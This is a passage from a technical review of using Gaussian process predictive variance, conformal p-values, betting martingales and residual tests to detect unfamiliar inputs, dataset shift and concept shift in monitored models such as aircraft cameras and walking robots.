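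A locally periodic kernel makes the more cautious assumption that the pattern can gradually change. It multiplies a periodic kernel by a squared exponential one. If the squared exponential kernel has a length scale of two days, the correlation between values at the same hour is 0.88 after one day, 0.32 after three and 0.04 after five. *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* applies such a kernel to the average electricity use of 370 Portuguese households. Its predictions followed the daily pattern for a few days beyond the data, then returned to the prior as the variance rose. This is probably the best compromise for a monitor, since the designer has to state how long the pattern can be trusted. The monitor would still miss a public holiday on the first day after the data ends, because the variance is still low then.

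### Whether more data weakens the alarm

Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model sees more familiar data, although unfamiliar inputs do not become less common. To demonstrate this, they fitted a Bayesian linear layer to features from a trained network to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. OOD detection worsened as the training set grew, until it approached that of an ordinary network with fixed weights.

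The objection is strong for models with a finite number of weights, which suffer from variance starvation, as random features do. It does not apply to an exact GP with a Matérn kernel on fixed inputs, whose variance outside the range of the data never falls below a positive level. This remaining variance is an advantage for a monitor, though D'Angelo and Henning question whether it should still be called "epistemic", since no amount of data from the training distribution would remove it.

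Tests of Bayesian networks with different amounts of data have had mixed results. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores beat the corresponding ordinary ones with 5,000 training images or fewer. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), which used digits and CIFAR-10 as normal data, found that OOD images sometimes had less epistemic uncertainty than normal ones, so detection was worse than chance. This happened with a small network trained on a large dataset, as Li and colleagues would predict, and also with a large network trained on little data, where the usual theory predicts the most uncertainty.

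### Inputs with many coordinates

Distance-based kernels can also make inputs nearly uncorrelated when the inputs have many coordinates. If each coordinate is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average squared distance between two inputs is d/6, where d is the number of coordinates. With a length scale of 1, the squared-exponential kernel's value at that distance is 0.43 for 10 coordinates and 0.0002 for 100. For 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, it is effectively zero. Every new input then has the full prior variance, and the monitor raises an alarm on all of them. *Operator Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes the same loss of correlation.

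Lengthening the length scale as coordinates are added prevents this. *Scalable Derivative Gaussian Processes via Exact Gradient Reduction* (2026) sets it so that two training inputs at the median distance have a correlation of 0.3. But the distances also become more alike as coordinates are added. With the squared exponential kernel and a typical value of 0.3, most random pairs have kernel values between 0.19 and 0.47 for 10 coordinates, and between 0.29 and 0.32 for 784. *Further Understanding of a Local Gaussian Process Approximation* (2024) proves that the kernel values approach a constant for Gaussian inputs. A new, ordinary input is then about equally far from all the training data, so its variance is hard to distinguish from that of an only slightly unusual input.

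Real images are less extreme because neighbouring pixels are related, so images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. That is presumably why the squared exponential kernel still detected clothing with an AUROC of up to 0.990.

The length scale is also harder to fit in high dimensions. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) generated data from a GP with 1,000 coordinates and tried to recover its length scale by maximum likelihood. When the optimization started from an unsuitable value, the gradient was so close to zero that the length scale did not move. In a monitor fitted this way, the software's default starting value would determine how far an input must be from the training data to raise an alarm.

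Work on this problem comes mainly from Bayesian optimisation, which uses a GP to search for the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, used a length-scale prior that favours longer values as the number of coordinates grows. With this change, ordinary GPs clearly outperformed more elaborate methods on several real tasks. *BO-Arena*, a benchmark from November 2026, describes a prior that grows with the square root of the number of coordinates as arguably the simplest solution so far. These studies measure the quality of the inputs the search finds. A length scale that suits a search could still be too long for an alarm, so an engineer would have to test it separately on unfamiliar inputs.

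Having many coordinates also raises the variance of some normal inputs. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026) point out in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* that an input at the edge of the allowed range has training data on one side only. At a corner, this happens in every coordinate, so only a quarter of the surrounding region lies inside the range with two coordinates, and only 1/64 with six. In tests with 50 random training inputs and two to six coordinates, the highest variance was usually near the boundary, whatever function the GP was modelling. Reflecting the kernel at the boundary removed 7% of the excess variance with two coordinates and 28% with six.

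In optimisation, the higher variance near the edges of the input range wastes evaluations on corners. For a monitor, it is partly justified because there are fewer data nearby, but it concentrates false alarms on normal inputs with extreme values. Such inputs are common when there are many coordinates. If inputs are spread evenly, the share within 5% of the range from at least one edge is 19% with two coordinates and 65% with ten. Raising the threshold to prevent these alarms also makes the monitor less sensitive in the interior, where a gap in the training data raises the variance less.

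## 2021 onwards: from a single alarm to a test for dataset shift

A high predictive variance marks one input as unusual but does not establish dataset shift. A plastic bag blowing past a car's camera can raise the variance for a few images while the road, light and weather stay the same. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) argues that a single sample can hardly establish a shift, because a rare event in unchanged conditions would look the same. Dusk, by contrast, is a shift that may make every image slightly unusual but none extreme.

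Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* that a sudden dangerous event needs a fallback during the same run, while a shift calls for slower measures such as retraining the model before later runs.

### Setting a threshold

An engineer can set a threshold for single inputs by computing the variance on familiar inputs kept out of the GP's training data and taking a high percentile. A threshold set on the training data tends to be too low, as it probably was in the bacteria study. Users of Alibi Detect, a software library for detecting shift, must also keep the reference set separate from the training data.

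If the threshold is the tenth-highest variance among 999 held-out images, a new familiar image has a 1% chance of exceeding it. This 1% is an average over the held-out sets the engineer might have collected. The true false alarm rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With only 99 images and the threshold at the highest variance, the average is still 1%, but the standard deviation is 1 percentage point.

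A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a 1% false alarm rate means about 1,080 false alarms an hour. Consecutive images look alike, so the alarms come in clusters. If each cluster lasts one second, there are 36 an hour, or one every 100 seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row doesn't help much against clusters. In the aircraft study, for example, 350 images in a row had high variance.

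To limit false alarms to one an hour, the threshold would have to be so high that only one familiar image in 108,000 exceeds it. A few thousand held-out images are too few to estimate that threshold reliably, and a threshold that high would miss many unfamiliar inputs. The alternative is to combine evidence from many inputs whose variance is only moderately high.

### Conformal p-values

The first step is to replace each variance with its rank. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) describes how to do this for any score that measures how unusual an input is. An engineer computes the score on n held-out familiar inputs, called the calibration set. For scores that rise on unusual inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input is

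p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 calibration images have a variance at least as high as the new image's, p is 5/100, or 0.05.

The guarantee requires the new score and the calibration scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This holds even if the GP has a bad kernel or the wrong length scale. But with a bad kernel the monitor misses more unfamiliar inputs, because their p-values are much the same as those of familiar ones.

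*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists several possible causes of a small p-value: a rare input from the training distribution, an OOD input, or data that were never independent and identically distributed. A long series of p-values is more informative than a single one, because the values spread evenly between 0 and 1 when inputs follow the training distribution and gather near 0 after a shift that raises the variance.

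### Betting against familiar data

Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and, before each input arrives, stakes it all on the p-value being small. The result multiplies the gambler's wealth by g(p), so after n inputs the wealth is

g(p₁) × g(p₂) × … × g(pₙ)

The bet is fair if g averages 1 when p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if p is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. Other bets, such as g(p) = εp^(ε−1), multiply the wealth by a larger factor when p is smaller. When ε is 0.5, this factor is 0.5/√p. In this example, conditions change after the third input.

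| Input | p-value | Wealth, simple bet | Wealth, 0.5/√p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 4.34 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 1.27 | 10.9 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 54.3 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 2.85 | 135.6 |

The wealth is a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value equals its current value. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most 1/C of ever reaching C. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas the percentile threshold has a 1% chance on each image.

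Betting can turn a weak detector of single inputs into a useful test for dataset shift. If the scores were Gaussian, the GP variance in the Jena group's ImageNet experiment would catch only about 23% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false alarm rate, but about 82% of unfamiliar images would have a p-value below 0.5. The simple bet would then reach 100 after about 23 independent unfamiliar images on average.

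### Detection delay

Detection delay is the number of inputs, or the time, between a change and the alarm. The calculation above assumes that the change happens at the start, when the wealth is still 1. Wealth gradually shrinks on familiar data, so a later change takes longer to detect. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) notes that all its martingales lose their capital when the data are exchangeable. With the bet 0.5/√p, the wealth typically falls by 18% per familiar input, so after 1,000 of them it is around 10⁻⁸⁴. If every later p-value were 0.04, the monitor would then need 216 inputs to reach 100, instead of 6 from a fresh start.

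Volkhonskiy and colleagues solve this by resetting the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. In simulations where the mean of a Gaussian signal changed, their method's detection delays were not significantly worse than those of optimal methods that know the distributions before and after the change.

Resetting invalidates Ville's bound, since a monitor that keeps starting again will eventually raise a false alarm. If the p-values are independent, a threshold of 100 guarantees only that false alarms are at least 100 inputs apart on average, which is about three seconds of video. Raising the threshold to 108,000 increases the guaranteed average to at least an hour. This delays detection only slightly because the wealth grows exponentially after a shift. With p-values of 0.04, reaching 108,000 takes 13 inputs, compared with 6 to reach 100.

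### Neighbouring video frames

These guarantees fail on raw video because consecutive frames are not exchangeable. If the first 12 frames of a familiar drive are nearly identical, they all get nearly the same p-value, which has about a 50% chance of being below 0.5. In that case, the simple bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 twelve times, which takes it past 100 in 0.4 seconds. The chance of a false alarm is therefore about 50% instead of the guaranteed 1%.

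Using fewer frames reduces the problem but lengthens the delay. If images five seconds apart were close to independent, the 23 images needed in the ImageNet example would take nearly two minutes to collect.

Correcting for the dependence afterwards is difficult. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) studies tests that monitor a classifier's error rates for each class. With thresholds set on shuffled data, the false alarm rate was between 0.68 and 0.99 on the same data in their original order. A correction for dependence, estimated from the first 600 steps, still left it between 0.56 and 0.74. The remaining false alarms came from real changes in the inputs over time. Setting the thresholds on data in their original order removed the false alarms but left the tests almost unable to detect the errors the experimenters had added.

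Exchangeability also fails if the monitored model keeps learning, the case studied in *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026). If a GP adds new inputs to its training data as it runs, as FLARE did, its predictive variance falls. The calibration scores then come from an earlier version of the model, trained on less data, and a real shift may go unnoticed.

### A reused calibration set

P-values computed from the same calibration set are not independent, even if the inputs are. If that set happens to contain unusually low variances, every later p-value will tend to be too small.

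One solution is to add each new input to the reference set before ranking the next. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states, the p-values are then independent for an exchangeable stream. But after a shift, unfamiliar inputs enter the reference set too and make later ones look ordinary. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the calibration set fixed and calculate the dependence exactly. The n calibration scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. For familiar data, the probability that new score number t falls in a particular gap is

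(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t)

With 19 calibration scores, the chance that the first new score is higher than all 19 is 1/20, or 5%. If it is, the chance for the second rises to 2/21, and if that one is higher too, the chance for the third is 3/22. Three p-values of 0.05 in a row are therefore about five times as likely as they would be if they were independent. Kuang and Xia set the odds of each bet from this formula, which restores Ville's bound.

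They tested the method on damaged CIFAR-10 images, using the entropy of a network's class probabilities as the score and allowing a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. With 20 calibration images, it reached an 80% detection rate after 28 images, while a standard conformal martingale needed 176. With 30 calibration images, the method needed 23 and the martingale 61, and with 50, they needed 20 and 40.

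They also prove that a small calibration set limits what any such test can detect, however long it runs. Watching the stream for longer gives more information only about the new distribution. If the familiar scores are Gaussian and the shift moves their mean by half a standard deviation, a test with a 5% false alarm probability for every possible distribution can detect the shift at most 72% of the time with 20 calibration scores and at most 97% with 50.

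The 5% is again an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer might prefer a guarantee for the particular set in use, but Kuang and Xia show that a test with that guarantee for every set and every distribution would detect a real shift no more than 5% of the time.

### Comparing a window with the familiar distribution

Another approach compares recent scores with familiar ones as two groups. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

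D = largest value over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores in a group that are at most x. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 variances from familiar inputs and a window of the 100 most recent variances. If 5% of the familiar variances exceed 0.2 but 25% of those in the window do, D is at least 0.20. For independent scores, a D above about 0.14 would be significant at the 5% level.

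Alibi Detect applies this test to a model's uncertainty. Seldon's *Model uncertainty based drift detection on CIFAR-10 and Wine-Quality datasets* argues that predictions probably get worse when more inputs fall in regions where the model is uncertain. GP variance could serve directly as the uncertainty measure.

Other researchers use ADWIN, an algorithm that looks for a point where the average of recent values changed. *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (2021) applies it to uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout and retrains the model after each alarm. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) compares several kinds of uncertainty as the input to ADWIN. Both monitor uncertainty instead of the error rate because measuring the error rate requires true labels. Although the first paper's title mentions concept drift, these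 methods, like GP variance, cannot detect a pure concept shift.

Window tests also accumulate false alarms. A KS test run at the 5% level on a new window every second would raise about 180 false alarms an hour on familiar data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and one batch of data per day. The population stability index (PSI), which compares histograms and is common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, although nothing had changed. With batches of 200, it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days.

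Chance differences between histograms explain most of this. With ten bins and 50 people, these differences produce an average PSI of about 0.18 per feature, close to the alarm level of 0.2. With 200 people, the average is about 0.05. The KS test raised false alarms on at most 0.4 days and detected the largest shift, a 20-year change in people's ages, on up to 90% of days.

Testing 14 independent features at the 5% level gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm per batch. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of features. Singh describes a substantial reduction in false alarms from the correction, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it. A GP avoids the problem of multiple tests by combining all the features into one variance, and a single 5% test on that variance has a 5% chance of a false alarm per batch.

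### Rain, distance and vehicle size

In 2021, Cai and colleagues tested a martingale monitor on their simulated emergency braking system. Their score is the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder for regression, not a GP variance. This network estimates the distance to the obstacle and also reconstructs the camera image from a compressed description. They assume that it reconstructs unfamiliar images badly.

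For each camera image, the monitor generates ten random reconstructions and converts their errors to p-values using 3,980 calibration images. It combines the p-values with a bet averaged over all values of ε between 0 and 1. It then takes the logarithm of the wealth from this bet, subtracts 4, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds 40.

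They trained the system in light rain and tested it on 50 simulated drives in heavier rain. The monitor detected the shift in all 50. It raised no false alarms on 50 familiar drives, though with so few drives the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6% per drive. It also detected all the drives behind a vehicle twice the usual size. When the training data left out distances between 15 and 45 metres, it missed 11 of 50 drives that included them. Giving more weight to pixels that influenced the distance estimate reduced the misses to 2 but caused 3 false alarms on the familiar drives. The monitor typically took 21 to 27 milliseconds per image, well within the 50 milliseconds between images.

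Cai and colleagues call the distance test a target shift and the vehicle test a label concept shift. But both tests also produced images unlike the training images, so they give no evidence that the monitor could detect a change in outputs alone. Including the estimated distance in the score did not make the monitor significantly better than methods that use only the input.

The ten reconstructions all come from one image, so they are not independent evidence about the environment. If an unusual but in-distribution image gives ten p-values of 0.01, the logarithm of the wealth is about 19, and the running total rises by 15. Three such images, or 0.15 seconds of driving, trigger an alarm. The monitor is therefore closer to a single-input alarm with a short memory than to a test for a lasting shift. The study plots individual drives but does not report an average detection delay.

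### A noisy camera and a new airport

The 2024 monitor by Hindy and colleagues reports delays on simulated taxiing images like those in the aircraft study. It uses the method of Luo and colleagues, in which a neural network receives one old and one new sample and guesses which is newer. If nothing has changed, it can only be right half the time. After n guesses, S of them correct, the wealth is

e^S / (0.5 + 0.5e)ⁿ

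so each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. The alarm threshold is 100.

One monitor checked the images for sensor damage, which the experimenters simulated by adding noise. Another tracked the aircraft's offset and heading, whose distribution changes at a new airport. The table compares the average number of iterations before an alarm, over 100 trials, with that of a conformal martingale based on distances to the nearest examples.

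| Change | Learned classifier | Conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |

Neither method raised a false alarm when nothing had changed. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 correct guesses in a row, so the delay in detecting added noise is close to the shortest possible. A smaller bet or a weaker classifier would lengthen the delay.

An iteration here is one image sampled from a whole taxiing run, not one video frame. This largely avoids the dependence between neighbouring frames, but it also means that a delay of 15 iterations is a delay of 15 runs. Luo and colleagues state that their method is not meant to trigger a safety response within a run. A fleet could collect 15 runs in a morning, but a single aircraft might take days.

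Knowing which monitor raised the alarm also helped to choose a repair. Noise increased the mean squared error of the position estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the sensor reduced it to 0.175, compared with 0.549 for retraining with equal weight on all the data. At the new airport, retraining with more weight on recent images reduced the error from 0.771 to 0.225, while replacing the sensor reduced it only to 0.759.

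### GP variance as the score

None of these stream experiments used GP variance as the score. The nearest work from 2025, *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, labels an input "unknown" if the data reduce its prior variance by too small a fraction. But it classifies each input separately and leaves the choice of cutoff to future work. Kuang and Xia's method accepts any score fixed in advance, so it could use GP variance, but they tested it with entropy.

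The evidence for using predictive variance to test for dataset shift is therefore indirect. In the 2019 aircraft study, the variance distributions for fog and evening light differed visibly from the noon distribution, and a KS test or a martingale could have measured how quickly that difference became significant. Either method would have needed images far enough apart in time, and noon images from several separate drives for calibration.

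A test on the stream could also detect a shift that lowers the variances, which no high-variance alarm can. If new inputs gather in the middle of the training data, as in Zhang and Wischik's example, the variances fall and the p-values move towards 1. A gambler would then lose money by betting only on small p-values, but could make money by betting on large ones. Kuang and Xia's method learns the direction of its bets from earlier inputs, so it can respond to either change. An alarm caused by falling variance would show that the inputs have changed, but it would be a poor reason to stop an aircraft, because the camera now records mostly familiar scenes.

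## 2023 onwards: monitors that also compare predictions with outcomes

Suppose a GP predicts how far a walking robot will move in the next second from its posture and latest command. The robot steps from a dry floor onto a wet one and its feet slide, so it covers only two thirds of the predicted distance. Its posture and commands are the same as in training, so the predictive variance stays low. This is concept shift, which the variance cannot reflect because its formula contains no outputs.

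A more sensitive test of the inputs would not help detect pure concept shift, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes but the input distribution does not. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that a monitor without access to outcomes can only compute a function of the inputs, and that this function's distribution stays the same if the input distribution does. The argument also applies to a martingale or window test that uses GP variance as its score. In the paper's tests of pure concept shift, none of its label-free measures changed.

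Giving the GP a camera image as an extra input might turn the concept shift into a covariate shift, if wet floors look different from dry ones. But in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026) argue that the shape and appearance of terrain alone are not enough to predict how a robot will slip. Their four-legged robot predicts foot slip and four other quantities from images before contact, then updates the predictor with what it measures while walking.

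Sensor faults can be just as hard to detect from the inputs. A camera knocked slightly to one side still produces ordinary-looking images, but the position estimated from them is wrong. Detecting this requires a second source of information. *ViSTR-GP* (2025), a method for detecting cyberattacks on robots, estimates joint angles from video and uses a GP to model the residuals expected without an attack.

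### Residuals in standard deviations

The simplest check on outcomes divides the residual, the observed output minus the predicted one, by its predicted standard deviation:

z = (y − m) / √(u + s²)

Here y is the observed output, m and u are the GP's mean and predictive variance, and s² is the noise variance. If the model is right, z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, so |z| exceeds 3 0.27% of the time. Romeres, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Anomaly Detection for Insertion Tasks in Robotic Assembly Using Gaussian Process Models*, had already used GPs to learn the forces during successful insertions of a part.

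In the next table, the GP always predicts that the robot will move 0.30 metres, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 metres.

| Situation | Distance moved (m) | Predictive standard deviation (m) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar posture, dry floor | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Familiar posture, wet floor | 0.20 | 0.01 | −4.5 |
| Unfamiliar posture, wet floor | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.7 |
| Unfamiliar posture, robot stuck | 0.00 | 0.15 | −2.0 |

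With an alarm limit of 3, the monitor detects the slip in the second row but not the identical slip in the third. It even raises no alarm when the robot has not moved at all. A monitor that checks only z is weakest far from the training data, because the prior variance usually matches the spread of the training outputs, so almost any output of ordinary size looks normal there.

An engineer can easily overlook this fault because small residuals seem to show that the model is working well. Statisticians use the same quantity to check GPs that imitate slow computer simulations. Following earlier work by Bastos and O'Hagan, *Multivariate emulation of computer simulators* (2015) treats a large number of outlying values as a sign of serious inadequacy. *Diagnostics for Stochastic Gaussian Process Emulators* (2019) describes the reverse problem in a deliberately bad model, where none of the 50 test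 residuals exceeded 2 in magnitude. This is mild evidence that the model's predicted uncertainty was too large, because a correct model would produce such a result about 10% of the time if the residuals were independent.

Even a monitor with a perfect model of the outcomes can miss a large change in the inputs. In *Conformal Blindness*, Szabadváry (2026) simulated pairs of Gaussian variables in which the expected value of y given x was half of x. After 10,000 pairs, the mean of x jumped from 0 to 20 and the mean of y from 0 to 10. This left the relation between x and y unchanged, so a conformal martingale that used the true density of y given x as its score did not grow. When both means moved to 2 instead, which broke the relation, the martingale exceeded 10²⁵⁵.

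The lack of an alarm did no harm in the first case, because the predictions remained as accurate as before. But this monitor had the true relation at every input, whereas a GP trained around x = 0 has no evidence about the relation at x = 20. Szabadváry recommends combining the outcome score with a score based on the inputs' distance from the familiar data, and this combination detected the jump in the example. GP variance could serve as the distance-based score.

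### Combining residuals over time

A slip of 0.02 metres is no larger than the noise in a single step, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence over many steps. But *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a model learned from finite data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so a test with enough observations will eventually raise an alarm even if the world has not changed.

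A monitor can use the GP's predictive variance to allow for the model's error, but only if it treats that error as shared between residuals. Suppose the robot repeats the same familiar step 100 times, and the GP's mean for that step is 0.01 metres too high, an error of one predictive standard deviation. If the monitor treats the residuals as independent, it calculates a standard deviation of 0.0022 metres for their average, and the model's error appears to be 4.5 standard deviations. But only the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres, averages out. The correct standard deviation for the average is therefore √(0.01² + 0.02²/100), about 0.0102 metres, so the error is unremarkable. When the inputs differ, the GP's posterior covariances between them show how much of the error they share.

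Testing each residual separately avoids this calculation but requires a wider limit. Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, search for the best input to a function that may change during the search. Their algorithm raises an alarm when

|y − m| > c (√u + s), where c = √(2 ln(π²t² / 3δ))

Here t is the number of observations since the last reset, and δ is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm if the function does not change. After an alarm, the algorithm discards its data and starts again. With δ = 0.05, c is 2.9 for the first observation and 5.2 for the hundredth. For a familiar posture in the robot example, this raises the limit from 0.087 to 0.155 metres, so the algorithm would catch a slip of 0.10 metres at the first observation but not at the hundredth.

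Brunzema and colleagues also point out that their test can detect a change only at the input it has just tried. Low variance and small residuals in one region are therefore no evidence that the function is unchanged elsewhere.

The size of a residual can also be a poor way to detect shifts when the residual has many coordinates. Suppose a residual has 50 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, and a fault moves one of them by 1.5. The sum of squares rises from 50 to 52.25 on average but has a standard deviation of about 10, so its AUROC is only about 0.56. The affected coordinate alone gives 0.86. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) found the same pattern in learned models that predict the effects of a robot's actions. On the weakest shifts, residual size reached an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. A score that concentrated on the directions in which weak shifts move the residual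 beat the strongest alternative by 0.04 to 0.21, except where every score was near its maximum.

Some faults change the pattern of the outputs without changing their average. A loose joint might make a robot shake while it still covers the expected distance. *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes* (2026) looks for such changes by testing whether the kernel settings that best fit recent data have changed. On series where an older Bayesian method also found the change, the new test's average detection delay was 52% shorter. It would have difficulty detecting slow drifts.

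### A walking robot on rocks and a rope

Marco, Morley and Tomlin (2023), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models*, built an outcome-based monitor for a real four-legged robot. The GP takes the robot's position in the room, its heading, and the commanded forward and turning speeds as inputs, and predicts the position and heading a tenth of a second later. None of these inputs describes the ground, so rocks change the robot's motion without directly changing them.

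At each moment the monitor draws 20 possible versions of the robot's dynamics from the GP. It feeds each version's prediction back in as the next input, 30 times, to produce a path three seconds long. It then compares these paths with the robot's measured path. Apart from a constant, the score is the average over the 20 paths of

Σ |observed state − predicted state|² / 2s²

where the sum runs over the 30 steps and s² is a fixed measurement noise variance.

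Greater uncertainty raises this score, whereas it lowers z. The average squared distance between an observation and a set of predictions equals the squared distance to their mean plus their variance. If the mean is wrong by 0.1 metres and the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, the average is 0.0125. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, the average is 0.26, while z falls from about 2 to 0.2 (ignoring noise). An uncertain prediction therefore cannot pass for a confirmed one, but the score does not distinguish an unfamiliar input from a wrong prediction.

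Predicting 30 steps ahead makes small, persistent forces easier to detect. If a rope pulls the robot 0.005 metres off course at each step and random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.01 metres per step, the pull is half a standard deviation after one step. After 30 steps, the pull adds up to 0.15 metres and the standard deviation of the accumulated disturbances is about 0.055 metres, so the pull is 2.7 standard deviations. But persistent errors in the model accumulate in the same way, so the GP has to predict normal walking very accurately.

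To improve the predictions, Marco and colleagues designed a kernel from prior knowledge of the robot. They start with examples of its motion, which can come from a simulator or from simple equations, and fit a sum of cosine waves to them. The fitted frequencies ω and phases φ then define the kernel:

k(x, x′) = Σ vⱼ cos(ωⱼ·x + φⱼ) cos(ωⱼ·x′ + φⱼ)

The fitted sum also serves as the GP's prior mean, so without further data the model predicts the motion in the examples. For the robot experiment, Marco and colleagues recorded these examples from the real robot as it walked in circles on flat ground for ten minutes, at ten samples a second. They used 1,500 waves in the sum.

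They then tested the robot on a similar circle under three new conditions. An anchored rope pulled it off course on part of the circle, rocks covered part of the path, or someone poked it with a pole. The table gives the share of time steps on which the score, rescaled between 0 and 1, exceeded 0.5.

| Condition | Designed kernel | Matérn kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 1.8% | 87% |
| Rope | 66.7% | 92.5% |
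| Rocks | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Poking | 79.0% | 97.3% |

With the Matérn kernel, the monitor was useless at this threshold because it raised alarms during most of the normal walk. The designed kernel clearly separated normal from disturbed walking. Its shares of 64% to 79% are not detection rates, because each disturbance affected only part of the walk and the rope was sometimes slack. The scores stayed low where the rope was slack, which suggests the monitor responded to the force itself.

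The 1.8% false alarm rate is probably lower than it would be in use. Marco and colleagues say they trained the model on the normal walk, and they rescaled the scores afterwards using all the conditions. A robot in service would need a threshold set beforehand on separate normal walks. Such a threshold might also improve the Matérn kernel's results, because its scores could still be higher on rocks than on flat ground. An AUROC would have shown whether they were.

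In a separate test of prediction accuracy, with the robot walking between random points, the designed kernel had lower error than the Matérn and squared exponential kernels, even when it used a quarter of the training data and they used all of it. With fewer than 1,500 waves, the long predictions became poor and the monitor became unreliable.

Rising variance probably contributed little to these results. With 1,500 cosine waves and about 6,000 training examples, the model is at risk of variance starvation, so its predictions could be confident even far from the training circle. The monitor would then need the outcomes to detect that those predictions were wrong.

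### "Unknown", normal or anomalous

*Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. Its knowledge score is the share of the prior variance that the data remove:

G = (prior variance − predictive variance) / prior variance

In the earlier example with training inputs at 0 and 1, G is 0.96 at 0.5, 0.45 at 2 and 0.03 at 3. Because G is a ratio, it stays the same if the output changes from metres to centimetres, so a limit on G is easier to interpret than a limit on the variance. The paper's formula for GPs divides by the prior variance at the input 0, which works only if the kernel has the same prior variance everywhere. With the ReLU kernel described earlier, the result at x = 10 could be as high as 34.

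The monitor first compares G with a threshold ρ. If G is below ρ, it returns "unknown", whatever the outcome. Otherwise it tests the residual, for example by classifying the observation as anomalous when z is beyond 3. In the robot table, if the prior standard deviation is about 0.15 metres, G is 0.996 in the first two rows and close to 0 in the last two. The monitor therefore classifies the first row as normal and the second as anomalous. It returns "unknown" for the last two, where a test on z alone would have classified a slipping or stuck robot as normal.

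The paper tests the full rule only on artificial data. A GP learned a curve from 50 points with inputs between 0 and 1, a few of which had outputs drawn at random between −5 and 5. It then had to find similar anomalies among 1,000 new points, some with inputs above 1. Excluding points with low knowledge scores improved anomaly detection considerably. Some improvement is expected when a detector can skip difficult cases, so a requirement for such a monitor should also limit how often it can return "unknown".

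The two experiments on real data use the knowledge score without the residual test. In the forecasts of Portuguese electricity use, the score fell as the variance rose, but someone still has to judge when a forecast has become useless.

The third experiment uses recordings of fetal heart rate, which have gaps when the mother or baby moves or an electrode is badly placed. Analysts usually interpolate across short gaps and discard long ones, but they disagree on the cutoff. In one randomly chosen recording from a hospital in Brno, the score fell much further in long gaps than in short ones. In a simple example with a squared exponential kernel, prior variance 1, noise variance 0.01 and one observation at each end of a gap, the score in the middle is 0.96 if the gap is one length scale wide, 0.64 if it is two and 0.04 if it is four. The second stage could not have checked the reconstructions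 because the missing heart rates were never recorded.

The paper's only suggestion for choosing ρ is a value at which the anomaly detector performs well enough on training data, but those inputs are nearly all familiar and say little about low scores. A designer could instead start from the smallest residual r that the monitor must not miss. For z to reach 3, the predictive variance must be at most (r/3)² − s², so with prior variance v the threshold should be

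ρ = 1 − ((r/3)² − s²) / v

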